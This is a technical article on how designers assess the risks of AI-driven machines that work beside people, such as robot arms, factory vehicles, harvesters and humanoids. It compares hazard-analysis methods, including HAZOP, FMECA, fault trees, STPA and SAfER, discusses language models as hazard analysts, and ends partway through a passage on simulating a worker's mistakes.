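# Risk assessment for AI-driven machines that work alongside people and meet unforeseen situations

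## The machines, the people beside them and what a risk assessment does

A collaborative machine is designed to work in a space it shares with people. Before anyone uses one, its designer carries out a risk assessment, a documented procedure for working out how the machine could injure somebody, how bad the injury would be, how likely it is, and whether the design has to change. Engineers have long done this for presses, saws and fenced-off robots, whose movements they specified themselves.

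Many newer machines contain learned components, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Machine learning "has not been a subject of machinery safety until now", according to *Safety of machinery* (2021), a short technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on how to assess such machines. These machines are hard to assess because a risk assessment works from a list of things that could go wrong, and a machine that chooses its own actions among people can get into situations that nobody has listed.

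### Four machines

A robot arm at an assembly bench holds a gearbox housing steady while a worker drives in the screws. A driverless factory vehicle carries pallets from the storage area to the workstations, along aisles where people also walk. An automated tree harvester drives into a stand of spruce, fells a tree, strips its branches and cuts the trunk into logs. A humanoid robot lifts boxes from a shelf onto a conveyor, next to employees who do the same job.

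The arm is the most familiar of these machines, but fear of breaking the rules still holds buyers back, although British health and safety law does not stop them. In *Britain's health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry* (2026), the national regulator, HSE, gives this as its reason for drafting guidance with industry. The harvester is harder to describe because it drives and manipulates objects at once, and both are difficult. In *Autonomy levels in mobile machine applications* (2025), the Finnish research institute VTT treats driving and manipulation as separate dimensions of autonomy, with two more for the operation and the mission of the whole system. A harvester that drives itself while a person works the crane needs a different assessment from one that does both itself.

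### What the learned components decide

Most such machines follow a chain that roboticists call "sense, understand, decide, act". *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), a report on a seminar of safety engineers and machine-learning specialists, explains this chain. In the factory vehicle, cameras and a laser scanner produce pixels and distances. A learned component uses these to identify pallets, trucks and people, and estimates where each is heading. A second learned component picks a route and a speed. Ordinary control software then turns the route and speed into commands for the motor and the brakes.

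An error at one stage can cause errors at later stages. If the perception software labels a crouching worker as a box, the planner may choose a route and speed that are suitable for passing a box but unsafe for passing a person.

Not every vehicle has learning at both points. ISO's 2021 report works through the example of a factory vehicle whose AI calculates only the preferred route and speed. The report does not cover safety-related sensors that use AI.

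### The basic terms

*Harm* is physical injury or damage to health. A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as the moving mass of the vehicle. *Risk* combines the severity of a harm with the probability that it occurs, so both frequent bruises and rare deaths can deserve attention. A *safety function* is a function whose failure would immediately raise the risk, such as stopping when a person comes too close. Playing a chime on arrival is probably not a safety function.

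A *safe state* is a condition in which the machine poses acceptable risk. For the factory vehicle, this is usually standstill. For the harvester, it depends on the moment, because stopping with a half-sawn tree in its grip does not make anyone safe. A humanoid that cuts power to its legs falls over, possibly onto someone. *Operating conditions* are the places, tasks, people and environment for which the designer built and assessed the machine. Vehicle engineers call them the operational design domain.

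### The procedure

ISO 12100 is the general standard for machinery. Its 2010 edition, which Standards Malaysia adopted unchanged as *MS ISO 12100:2012* (2012), lists five actions for the designer to take in a fixed order.

To **set the limits** of the machine, the designer writes down who will use it and for what, how far it can move, how long its parts last, and in what temperature, dust or rain it may run. The designer also includes foreseeable misuse and people who never chose to be near the machine, such as office staff and visiting children. This step is straightforward for a vehicle without AI, because its routes, speed and contact with people are fixed in advance. ISO describes a vehicle with AI as moving variably within a predetermined boundary, and lists the interaction between people and machine within that boundary as "undetermined". Brake wear also becomes only partly predictable.

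To identify the hazards, the designer goes through the machine's life from transport to scrapping, and through sixteen categories of task, including feeding, cleaning, clearing a jam and restarting after an unplanned stop. For each, the designer asks what happens when the machine works and when it malfunctions, including through software errors. The designer also considers people's reflexes, their lapses of attention, their habit of taking the easiest way, and the pressure on them to keep production running. Analysts have several structured methods for this step.

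**Risk estimation** starts with severity, both the most likely injury and the worst foreseeable one. It then considers probability, which depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone could avoid or limit the harm. For the vehicle, that means how many people cross the aisle, how often the vehicle fails to yield, and whether a walker has room to jump aside. Designers may use numbers where good data exist, but in many applications only a qualitative estimate is possible. A clean accident record does not count as proof of low risk. The AI also adds to the risk, and ISO's list of its contributions for the vehicle includes higher speed, sharper acceleration, sudden changes of direction and movement into places without enough clearance.

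**Evaluate it.** The designer judges whether the risk is already low enough. If it is, the work on that hazard ends here.

The designer reduces the risk in a strict order, first changing the machine itself, then adding guards and protective devices, and only then relying on warnings and instructions. Training may not replace a technical measure that is practicable. ISO's vehicle gets a speed limit low enough that contact does no harm. It also gets sensors that slow, stop or reroute it when someone is near, with a detection field that adjusts to the vehicle's speed.

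Then the designer repeats the cycle, since a safeguard can create a new hazard. For example, a vehicle that brakes hard for every pedestrian may throw its load at one of them. When neither redesign nor guarding reduces the risk enough, the standard's flowchart has the designer consider whether the limits can be specified again.

### Where the procedure assumes foresight

The word "foreseeable" appears at nearly every step. The limits cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, which ISO 12100 ties to "readily predictable human behaviour". The designer then looks for reasonably foreseeable hazards and estimates the risk to people whose exposure is reasonably foreseeable. Risk reduction counts as adequate only once the designer has considered all operating conditions and all the ways people intervene in the machine.

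Standards Malaysia's text of the standard includes hazards that appear unexpectedly, such as explosions, unintended start-ups, lightning and earthquakes. These are known hazards whose timing is unpredictable. A designer can put a shield over a hydraulic hose without knowing when it will burst, because hoses are known to burst. The procedure also assumes that any hazard left without protection will sooner or later hurt someone, but this assumption covers only hazards that somebody has identified.

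An *unforeseen situation* is a combination of surroundings, human behaviour and machine behaviour whose general type the assessment did not consider. Any of the three can be the unexpected element.

*Surroundings.* A storm has blown down part of the stand where the harvester is working, leaving trunks bent under one another and under tension. The harvester's software was trained on standing trees. When the saw cuts through one of these bent trunks, the trunk springs sideways and could hit the forester.

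Designers predict carelessness fairly well, but they are worse at predicting how people adapt to a machine over months. Workers who learn that the factory vehicle always yields may start stepping in front of it to make it wait, and may keep doing so after someone moves the shelves and blocks its view of the corner. A machine's caution can add to this problem. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025), a workshop summary, reports that mobile robots often halt when people are near and so disrupt the work. ISO 12100 warns that a safeguard that slows production gives people a reason to defeat it.

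Training can leave a machine with behaviour that nobody intended and no test revealed. Some machines also keep learning while in use. ISO describes a laser cutter that pushes finished parts out of a metal sheet with 180 pins and more than 2,500 suction cups. When a part jams, the machine tries another way to remove it and shares what it learns with every other machine of the same type. A cutter may therefore change its movements months after its risk assessment because a part jammed in another factory.

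The standard is slowly beginning to address this last kind of surprise. ISO members began voting in July 2026 on a third draft of a new edition, with enquiry in Germany open until mid-September, according to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026). The two earlier drafts failed. The preview text in Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) brings artificial intelligence into the scope and adds a reference to its "self-evolving behaviour", the term in EU machinery law for behaviour that changes through machine learning. IBF Solutions, which sells risk-assessment software, calls the third draft essentially editorial in *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* and warns readers not to expect specific guidance on AI. For details of self-evolving behaviour, it refers them to ISO's 2021 report.

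### A component that breaks and a component that chooses badly

Suppose the factory vehicle hits a worker. The cause might be a loose cable to the laser scanner, which a technician can replace. It might also be that the scanner measured correctly and the software ran as its developers had built it, but the vehicle took a fast path round a blind corner because that path had usually saved time in training. Replacing the planning computer with an identical one would not fix this, and a backup copy of the software would choose the same path.

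Morozov and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that runs near human workers without safety sensors. It may be perfectly reliable, performing its function every time, and still be dangerous. For the same reason, Troubitsyna and colleagues regard a "safety metric" for a learned component as a contradiction in terms. Safety is a property of the whole system in its setting, so a component on its own can be assessed only for performance.

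The terms used in machinery safety describe the loose cable much better than the bad choice. The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 defines a failure as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function, and a note excludes items consisting only of software. The definition in Certifico's preview no longer has that exclusion, and a fault can now result from a deficient specification or design. This is an improvement, but it helps only where the vehicle broke a written requirement, and the vehicle met its specification if no one had thought about the blind corner.

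Marea de Koning, who spent four years studying automated off-road machinery at Tampere University in Finland, also separates the two problems. *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery* (de Koning, 2025) lists six areas where such machines struggle to comply with safety standards, with run-time failures listed separately from algorithmic failures and from intended behaviour derived from data.

### Narrow the conditions, or manage the surprise

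Tampere University's *Advancing the safety of AI-driven machinery requires closer collaboration with humans* (2024) reports De Koning's conclusion that it is practically impossible to anticipate every way a hazard can arise and make sure the AI copes with each. In her view, safety work must therefore put more effort into managing unforeseen events. Simple arithmetic supports this. Ten floor conditions, ten kinds of lighting, twenty loads and twenty possible pedestrian actions already make 40,000 combinations, without counting any variation the software adds.

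The danger with AI-driven machines, de Koning says in Tampere University's *Marea de Koning* (2025), is "that we'll overestimate their intelligence". She proposes an additional module that would assess risks while the machine works and activate the fixed safety functions as needed.

The conventional answer is to return to the flowchart and tighten the machine's specified limits until its risks can be foreseen well enough. ISO takes this approach and concludes that its existing method can "completely" address the risks that AI introduces, provided the machine stays within the use and limits its manufacturer has set. This conclusion does little to refute de Koning because it depends largely on the report's scope, which excludes the hardest cases: machines meant to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects, and AI in the safety system itself.

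The worked example supports a better argument, which is that a designer can foresee outcomes instead of causes, because there are far fewer of them. ISO names the same hazard for the vehicle with AI and the vehicle without it, namely collision with a bystander or an obstacle. A designer who caps the speed so that contact does no harm does not need to know which of the 40,000 combinations led to the contact. The laser cutter is the extreme case. Its movements may change every week, but ISO sees no need for any additional safety measure because guards keep people away from the cutting table.

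This works for a light arm or a slow vehicle, but not for a harvester, which has to be strong enough to fell a tree. Capping its force enough to make it harmless to people would make it useless as a harvester. Keeping people away is not simple outdoors either. The German commission for occupational safety in standardisation, KAN (2025), says designers of driverless farm machinery must assume that the public can generally walk into the danger zones.

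Some limits are also much easier to enforce than others. A vehicle can check its own speed and position more easily than it can check that everyone in the aisle has had the safety briefing, or that nobody has left reflective foil where the scanner will detect it. A limit does not protect people if the machine can cross it without anyone noticing. Troubitsyna and colleagues found that industry specifies operating conditions poorly and inconsistently, and has no common understanding of what risk is acceptable when a machine leaves them.

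Neither side has accident figures. Morozov and colleagues report that mobile robots have spread quickly in warehouses, where tasks are clearly defined, and slowly in open settings. This shows that narrow conditions are practical, but it is not direct evidence about injuries. De Koning says that many questions remain about how well her risk assessment method works in design, and nobody had built the reasoning module when she summed up the research. On the arguments alone, narrowing the conditions should come first wherever the machine or a physical barrier can enforce the limit, because it is simpler and does not depend on software being right. This approach covers most of the arm's work, much of the factory vehicle's and less of the harvester's. It is harder to justify for the humanoid, because developers are building robots such as Figure 01 to be general-purpose, and one that is fenced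 in and given a single task would offer a buyer little more than an arm does.

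## Finding hazards by expert analysis

Narrowing the operating conditions reduces the number of hazards, but someone still has to identify them. Usually, people who know the machine, the site and the work meet and fill in a worksheet. They are largely free to choose which worksheet to use. Adriaensen and Pintelon (2021) noted in *An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application* that the standards for collaborative robots prescribed no particular method.

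The methods differ mostly in where the team starts. It can start from accidents it remembers, a function of the machine, one of its parts, one feared accident, a command, or the habits of the people nearby.

### Guided discussion and guide words

HAZID (hazard identification) is a guided discussion. The team begins with a written scope covering the people, places, equipment, activities and time period, plus any accident scenarios it already knows. A facilitator asks the team to name unwanted events. For each event, the team records the causes, consequences, severity, likelihood and the controls it wants, producing a ranked table.

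Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues at the University of Queensland tried this on driverless haul trucks in a surface mine (*Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*). One event in their table is a stopped truck driving off after a person has walked up to it. The participants listed seven causes, including a failed parking brake and mixed messages between the field and the control room. The least obvious cause is that a truck recovering from a fault usually travels some distance before it recognises obstacles again. A HAZID worksheet has no prompt that leads to that cause, so someone on the team has to know it already.

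A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) prompts the team with guide words such as *no*, *more*, *less* and *reverse*. In the chemical industry, where the method began, engineers go through a plant section by section and combine these words with each parameter, such as flow or pressure. For the factory vehicle, the team would take a function such as stopping for a person, pick a parameter such as braking, and consider no braking, less braking and late braking. For each deviation that could really happen, the team records the causes, consequences, existing safeguards and further action in a table.

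The prompts make a team consider combinations it would otherwise skip. But the traditional words fit a learned component badly. For example, a team can easily interpret "less braking", but "less route" makes little sense as a question.

In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (2025), Colin Chambers, of the science division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, adapts several traditional methods to a small driverless flatbed that carries materials and parts around a manufacturing cell. The vehicle has cameras and a laser scanner, and a "black-box" AI makes every steering and speed decision. Chambers adds HAZOP guide words including "Misinterpretation", "Overconfidence" and "Drift", which refers to performance that worsens as the surroundings change. Two rows of the HAZOP worksheet, slightly shortened, are shown below.

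| Column | Navigation system | Path planning |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Sensor input | Model confidence |
| Guide word | Misinterpretation | Overconfidence |
| Deviation | Vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space | Vehicle overestimates its clearance and tries a risky manoeuvre |
| Causes | Glare; drift in sensor calibration | Poorly validated confidence scores; no measure of uncertainty |
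| Consequences | Collision with people or fixed structures; production stops | Collision with people or equipment; damaged goods; system lockout |
| Existing safeguards | Remote override; emergency stop buttons | Human supervision; geofencing |
| Action | Validate sensor data in real time; test in all likely environments | Explain the confidence scores; build uncertainty into path planning |

An engineer who has never trained a neural network could probably use these rows, which is much of their appeal. But Chambers labels the worksheets conceptual and leaves out hardware faults and "crossover" faults, which presumably combine hardware and software. The omission is awkward because calibration drift, in the first row, is close to being a hardware fault.

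Chambers calls the case practical evidence for the adapted methods. The case shows that the new words produce sensible rows, but Chambers reports no ordinary HAZOP of the same vehicle, so we can't tell whether an ordinary HAZOP would have missed any of them.

### Parts that fail, and accidents traced backwards

In failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), the team lists the machine's parts and records each part's function, the ways it can fail, the cause of each failure and its effect on the whole machine. The team then ranks the failures by how much they matter. This works very well for a brake, but less well for a route planner that picks a fast path round a blind corner, because no part has failed.

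Chambers works around this by broadening what counts as a failure mode. The FMECA worksheet has four rows, for misreading the surroundings, failing to settle on an action, hostile interference with the sensors, and contaminated training data, and gives each a risk score. The broader definition is somewhat less clear, because contaminated training data is a reason a vehicle might behave wrongly, not a kind of wrong behavior. Two teams could easily file the same problem under different rows.

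People are also hard to represent in a parts list. The Queensland haulage group listed a manned vehicle as a component and "monitoring position on screen" as one of its functions. The failure modes were the driver checking the screen too rarely, the driver looking at it too much, and dust or glare making it hard to read. These are real problems, but participants said FMECA was hard to apply to people working within a whole system.

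**Fault trees** work backward from an accident to its causes. The team puts one accident at the top of the tree and asks what could directly cause it. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them when the accident requires all of them together. The team repeats the question for each cause until it reaches basic events that it chooses not to divide further. The output is the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the accident.

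Suppose a worker is standing in the factory vehicle's path. The vehicle hits the worker (H) if the brakes fail (B), or if the camera system (C) and the laser system (L) both miss the worker:

H = B OR (C AND L)

On this tree the two detection systems back each other up. Now suppose both use learned components, and that neither set of training data contained crouching people. Call that gap D, and write c and l for the faults that belong to one system only. Then C is "c OR D", L is "l OR D", and the tree reduces to:

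H = B OR D OR (c AND l)

The gap in the training data is now enough to cause the collision by itself, and the second detector gives no protection against it. One of the eleven basic events in Chambers's collision tree, insufficient or biased training data, appears in two places. An analyst will notice such overlap only after giving the shared cause the same label on both branches, which takes some knowledge of how the developers trained each system.

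Fault trees also depend on who draws them. Umair Siddique, an independent safety researcher, holds that five experienced engineers given the same system will produce five different trees. In *The Competence Shadow* (2026), he regards this as legitimate disagreement between experts, not sloppiness. He may be right, but the variation means that one engineer's tree is weak grounds for calling an analysis complete.

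### Commands that are unsafe in context

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the observation that an accident can happen while every part works, if a controller, whether software or a person, gives a command that is wrong for the situation. The *STPA Handbook*, by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, divides the analysis into four steps. Gianpiero Negri, who heads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, has applied them to a warehouse vehicle that shares its floor with pickers and maintenance staff. His slides in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) supply most of the figures for the example below, in which the vehicle may have to stop and yield to a pedestrian.

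**Losses and hazards.** The team first names the losses it wants to prevent, here the injury or death of a worker. Then it names the hazards, which STPA defines more narrowly than machinery safety does. An STPA hazard is a condition of the whole system that should never occur and that leads to a loss in the worst circumstances. "Moving at speed close to a person" is a hazard in this sense, but the vehicle's moving mass is not, because a vehicle has to move. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint. Negri's constraint is that the vehicle must go no faster than 1.0 metre per second within two metres of a person, and no faster than 0.5 metres per second within one metre. The handbook advises listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. It also warns against listing causes such as brake failure at this stage, because that narrows the search too early.

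The team draws a **control diagram**, which shows who controls what. Negri's diagram has a human operator at the top, the navigation software in the middle and the physical vehicle at the bottom. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. Each controller has a *process model*, which is its current picture of what it controls. For the vehicle, this includes where the software locates the people around it. *Considering human/machine interactions*, from the University of York, gives a similar diagram for a robot arm, showing an operator, the arm and the manufacturing process.

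**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the team asks when it would be dangerous. Thomas (2013) gives four types of unsafe control action: a necessary command is missing, a command is unsafe, it comes too early or too late, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. The table applies these types to the stop command that makes the vehicle yield. The second row is an added illustration, and the others follow Negri's analysis.

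| Type | The stop command when a pedestrian is near |
|---|---|
| Missing | A person is within braking distance and the vehicle keeps going |
| Unsafe when given | The vehicle stops at a blind corner, and the pedestrian walks round it into the path of another vehicle |
| Too late | The software takes 150 milliseconds because the fleet is overloaded; at 2 metres per second the vehicle covers another 30 centimetres |
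| Ends too soon | The vehicle sets off again while the person is still 0.8 metres away |
| Goes on too long | The vehicle stands still with nobody there, after mistaking an object for a person |

Negri counts the last row as lost working time, not as a danger. It might become dangerous if impatient workers climb over the vehicle.

Finally, the team works out what could cause each unsafe command. Negri gives several explanations for the missing stop. A passing vehicle blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds, and a person steps into the gap. Staff wear yellow vests that do not match the training data. The lighting shifts towards a colder white over three months, and the accuracy of the perception software falls from 98.2 to 91.7 percent without triggering an alarm. Fleet growth alone can cause the late stop, because running 50 vehicles on a system designed for 20 raises the delay from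 22 to 180 milliseconds. No component breaks when staff wear the vests or the fleet grows, so a team working from a parts list would probably miss both causes.

Negri's selected scenarios include none for the early restart, so a team would have to think of one. For example, the vehicle might stop because of a fallen box. A worker assumes it has stopped for her and begins to cross, just as the software finds a way round the box and drives off. STPA can handle this because the handbook treats people as controllers with their own process models, which it calls mental models. Here the worker's mental model was wrong, and the vehicle gave her no way to correct it.

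Analysts then write requirements to address the causes. One of Negri's requirements is that the stop command must follow detection of a person inside braking distance within 100 milliseconds in 95 percent of cases and within 150 milliseconds in all cases. This does not protect a person whom the software never detects. A separate requirement sets the detection target at 98 percent of 50,000 scenarios, which allows 1,000 misses. STPA identified the problem, but someone still has to choose the target.

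In March 2026 the Amazon work was a design study, and Negri had not yet scheduled a trial with ten vehicles. Teams tend to struggle with the last step of STPA, building scenarios. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), Thomas proposed a more formal way to do it, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. In 2023 *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* reported that real-world examples and practical guidance were still hard to find.

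### What people may do, and where

A control diagram tells a team that a pedestrian can step in front of the vehicle. It gives less help with why she would. SAfER, short for Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience, concentrates on that question. The team first lists the signs that people need to watch to tell whether the operation is safe, and asks how the design could make those signs easier to see. It then goes through seven general ways in which people decide what to do:

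- avoiding or forgetting the task
- acting on habit
- guessing
- copying others, or what worked before
- following cues
- following the procedure
- reasoning it out

For each way of deciding, the team writes down what a person who decides that way would do on this site, what could happen as a result, and whether the design should promote, tolerate or prevent that action.

Under "copying", participants in the haul-truck workshop identified a driver who assumes that the trucks will follow existing wheel tracks, which can lead to a collision when a truck changes its path. Under "habit", they identified people who park in a truck's way because they expect it to stop. They also identified drivers who have learned to cut corners to stay out of a truck's projected path, a habit the team wanted to promote because it keeps the trucks moving. Of the six methods, SAfER is the best fit for adaptation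 over months, such as workers stepping in front of the factory vehicle to make it wait. Its output is closer to a list of design improvements than to a ranking of risks, and several participants said they did not see it as a risk assessment.

The surroundings need similar treatment, because a learned component can work well in some lighting and badly in other lighting. *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* (Camilli, Felderer and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to include them in the analysis. Its example is a robot arm that learns from a worker's demonstrations how to sort objects from a conveyor belt. The model uses an existing risk-modelling language to link five kinds of entry, including situations, indicators, events and goals. For example, close interaction is a situation, and one indicator of it is that a person and the robot share a space. This situation exposes the system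 to an event, too little distance between them, which damages the goal of avoiding contact.

They added the *domain feature*, a measurable property of the surroundings that affects what the learned component perceives. Examples are the light level, the worker's speed (0 to 2 metres per second) and the robot's speed (0.5 to 2 metres per second). In a follow-up, *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021) fitted the model to the steps of ISO 12100 and used it to guide a simulation. Speeding up the simulated conveyor from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second led to a breach of the safety distance.

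Stating conditions as numeric ranges was useful because an engineer can test light levels from 100 to 10,000 lux, whereas "poor light" in a HAZOP row is vague. But the evidence was a worked example and a simulated demonstration, with no trial in a working factory. The model also contains only the features its builder chooses, so it cannot represent Chambers's reflective floor if floor reflectivity is left out.

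### Which method finds more?

Hassall and colleagues are among the few to have compared four of these methods on automated machines. They ran three one-day workshops in 2021, on driverless haul trucks, an automated longwall (a machine that cuts coal underground) and a remotely controlled coal-processing plant. Eight or nine people from industry attended each. Every group tried HAZID, FMECA, SAfER and STPA and rated each method from 1 to 5.

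| Method | Finding threats | Judging size of impact | Choosing actions | Overall effectiveness | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAfER | 4.25 | 3.50 | 4.13 | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| STPA | 4.13 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 3.83 | 3.25 |
| HAZID | 4.00 | 3.89 | 3.44 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.71 | 3.63 | 3.75 | 3.70 | 3.63 |

These results are too weak to show that the newer methods are better. Only eight or nine people answered most of the follow-up questions, and the gap between first and last in overall effectiveness is 0.26 points. If two respondents had marked SAfER one point lower on each of the three effectiveness questions, its score would have dropped to 3.71 and the gap would have nearly disappeared. The report's abstract also describes SAfER as the best at judging the size of impacts, but the report's own table shows it tied for last on that measure.

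The follow-up survey from the haulage workshop, which covered driverless vehicles moving among people, is missing, and the researchers could not establish why. The follow-up ratings therefore come entirely from the other two groups. The missing answers might have changed the results, because in the survey taken beforehand the haulage participants gave FMECA only 2 out of 5 for finding threats, while the longwall participants gave it 4.

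Each method also got only 75 minutes, including the introduction, and the order was always the same. Each group had already discussed the same machine three times when it reached STPA in the afternoon. Participants gave SAfER the highest overall mark, although no group finished its SAfER analysis and the haulage group left three of the seven strategies blank.

Even a large and complete survey would have measured only how productive each method felt to participants, who have no way of knowing which hazards it missed. To learn which method finds more real hazards, researchers would have to give separate teams the same machine and one method each, then check their lists against hazards later discovered in use. The Queensland workshops had no such record of later hazards, and the researchers observed that all four methods produced similar information. They also reviewed earlier literature, keeping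 20 of the more than 600 papers they screened, and found the comparisons between old and new methods "quite equivocal".

One direct trial favours STPA. Kim's slides on subsea engineering describe work, published in 2014, in which Japan's space agency tried STPA on an uncrewed spacecraft. It found everything the fault tree had, as well as design flaws, software errors and hazardous interactions that the fault tree had missed. This is better evidence than a satisfaction score, although the spacecraft did not operate around people.

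The researchers suggest combining parts of the methods: a diagram of who interacts with what, a HAZID or an STPA-style FMECA, and a version of SAfER that also ranks risks. This seems sensible for a machine with learned components, mainly because the diagram, the parts list and the list of human strategies direct attention to different things, but nobody has shown that the combination finds more hazards.

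### Language models as analysts

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, measures language models against engineers using 3,000 hazard analyses that certified engineers had written for real car projects. All the analyses concern one malfunction, in which a car produces drive force when it should not. Nine models received the traffic situation and had to identify the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. Another model scored their answers against the engineers' versions, and on a sample its scores agreed closely with those of human experts.

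With a few worked examples in the prompt, all nine models scored above 0.95 out of 1 at naming who could get hurt. The best score for describing how the accident unfolds in the particular situation was 0.2. In one case, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a car on a straight road hitting the vehicle in front, and lost marks for omitting the slope and the distance. That seems a little harsh, because the situation as Wu and colleagues print it gives the distance but no slope. The models did even worse at classifying the risk.

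Siddique summarizes earlier tests of other methods. Qi and colleagues found that only 19 to 37 percent of the HAZOP scenarios that four models generated were valid, and Charalampidou and colleagues found that about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA needed correction. These models are old, and the nine in *SAFARI* are no longer the strongest available, so the scores probably understate what a team could get today.

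Siddique's own worry would survive better models. An engineer who starts from an AI draft, he argues, tends to check what is on the page instead of looking for what is missing. He calls this narrowing the "competence shadow" and puts numbers on it. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85 percent of the hazards and the AI finds 65 percent. Reading the draft first leaves the engineer with 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 17 percent, of the usual ability to find anything new. The three factors stand for the AI's framing, the effort that goes into checking, and self-doubt about findings the AI did not share. Managers also cut the available time to 60 percent. The share of hazards found is then

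0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

which is well below the 0.85 of the engineer alone. If the engineer does the analysis first and asks the AI for gaps afterwards, Siddique's result is about 0.90.

Siddique acknowledges that the factors are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety work. He says that time pressure also affects the engineer who goes first, but his formula for that case leaves it out. With the same cut to 60 percent, the engineer finds 51 percent alone and the total is about 67 percent, no better than starting from the draft. On these numbers, going first helps only if the engineer has enough time to do it properly.

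The concern still has some support from outside engineering. Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Until somebody runs the experiment with safety engineers, having the team write its own hazard list before it opens the AI's looks like the better default, since it takes little effort.

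For the humanoid, a language model may have to do more than check the list. According to *ARGOS* (2026), an analysis that starts from a fixed set of functions, such as *navigate* and *lift*, fails when a robot takes open-ended spoken instructions, because each instruction can create a behaviour nobody listed. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) has a language model analyse each command before the robot acts. The model fills in a twelve-cell grid, checking the task, the surroundings and the user for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. It is told to flag anything it does not know about the user rather than assume it is harmless. Human teams could copy that rule, since none of the worksheets above has a column for what the team does not know.

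### What nobody in the room thinks of

Chambers's worksheet covers unforeseen situations under the guide word "Generalisation Failure", where the deviation is a vehicle that does not respond properly to an arrangement of obstacles it has never met. The listed consequences are deadlock, an inability to get round the obstacle, and a call for manual help. Collision is not listed. The row describes a vehicle that stops when it meets something new, but a vehicle that mistakes a new obstacle for empty floor will keep driving and could hit it. The guide word identified the right subject, but the analyst still had to imagine the bad outcome.

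STPA eases this limit more than the others do, because the team has to imagine only the command and the context in which it is dangerous. "No stop command while a person is within braking distance" covers the yellow vests, the cold lighting and any cause that nobody has thought of. As with a speed cap, the safeguard can work whatever the cause, as long as it does not share the blind spot.

The analyst still has to imagine the context. For the harvester, the command is "cut" and the dangerous context is a trunk bent under tension after a storm. An analyst who has only seen standing spruce will miss this hazard, even after going through all four types of unsafe command. A forester who has cleared storm damage would identify it immediately, if the company invited one to take part. A language model might also identify it, because loggers know the danger well, but someone would first have to think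 to tell the model that the machine will work after storms.

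## Searching for dangerous situations that nobody listed

To find hazards that a workshop missed, engineers can simulate the machine, have a program try thousands of situations, and examine the ones that end badly.

### Known and unknown, safe and hazardous

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from 2022, covers vehicles that cause harm even though no part has failed. It sorts situations into four groups by whether the engineers know about them and whether they are safe or hazardous. The search is for situations in the unknown and hazardous group.

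*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes how engineers look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that expose a weakness in the vehicle. They reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. They also test the known situations and search for unknown ones. When the search finds a failure, the situation in which it occurred moves from unknown and hazardous to known and hazardous, and a redesign can then make it safe. The aim is to shrink the unknown hazardous group. Nobody can give an example from that group for their own machine, because any situation they could name would already be known.

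Much of this carries over to factories and work sites. The factory vehicle that takes a fast path round a blind corner is dangerous even though no part is broken, and ISO 21448 addresses this kind of problem. For light or slow machines, a low enough speed cap also makes many unknown situations safe, an option mostly unavailable for cars.

Other machines work under different conditions from cars on a road. Lanes, signs and traffic rules limit what a car can meet, but a forest has no lanes. A manufacturer can learn from thousands of identical cars, while an assembly cell may be the only one of its kind. People not only cross the machine's path but also hand it parts, reach into it and clear its jams. Whether a situation counts as known also depends on whom the engineers have asked, as with the storm-bent trunk.

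### A simulated worker who makes mistakes

A simulation search needs a model of the machine and the worker, a set of actions the worker can take, a score for how close each run comes to harm, and an algorithm that uses the scores to look for worse runs. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) gives an example simple enough to follow in full.

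A worker supplies parts to a robot arm, which machines each part and loads it onto a driverless vehicle. The normal cycle has six steps: walk to the storage station, pick up a part, wait for the vehicle to pass, walk back, put the part down, and wait for the vehicle to return. These steps use four actions, so a worker who could do any action at any step would have 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences. The worker can also walk faster or slower and put the part down in different places on the table. With five values for speed and five for each of the two table coordinates, there are 512,000 possible behaviours, too many to simulate.

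The program first removes impossible sequences, such as those where the worker puts down a part they never picked up, which leaves 266. It then sorts these by how many slips separate them from the normal cycle. A slip is an action added, skipped or replaced, or two neighbouring actions swapped. For example, if the worker waits before putting the part down instead of afterwards, the sequence is one slip from normal.

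Next, the program simulates the sequences in that order, at normal speed and with normal placement. It scores every moment of a run and keeps the highest score, *r*:

- r = 0 if the robot is moving slower than 250 millimetres per second
- r = e^(−d) if it is faster and the worker is d metres away
- r = 1 + F/F_max if it is faster and touching the worker

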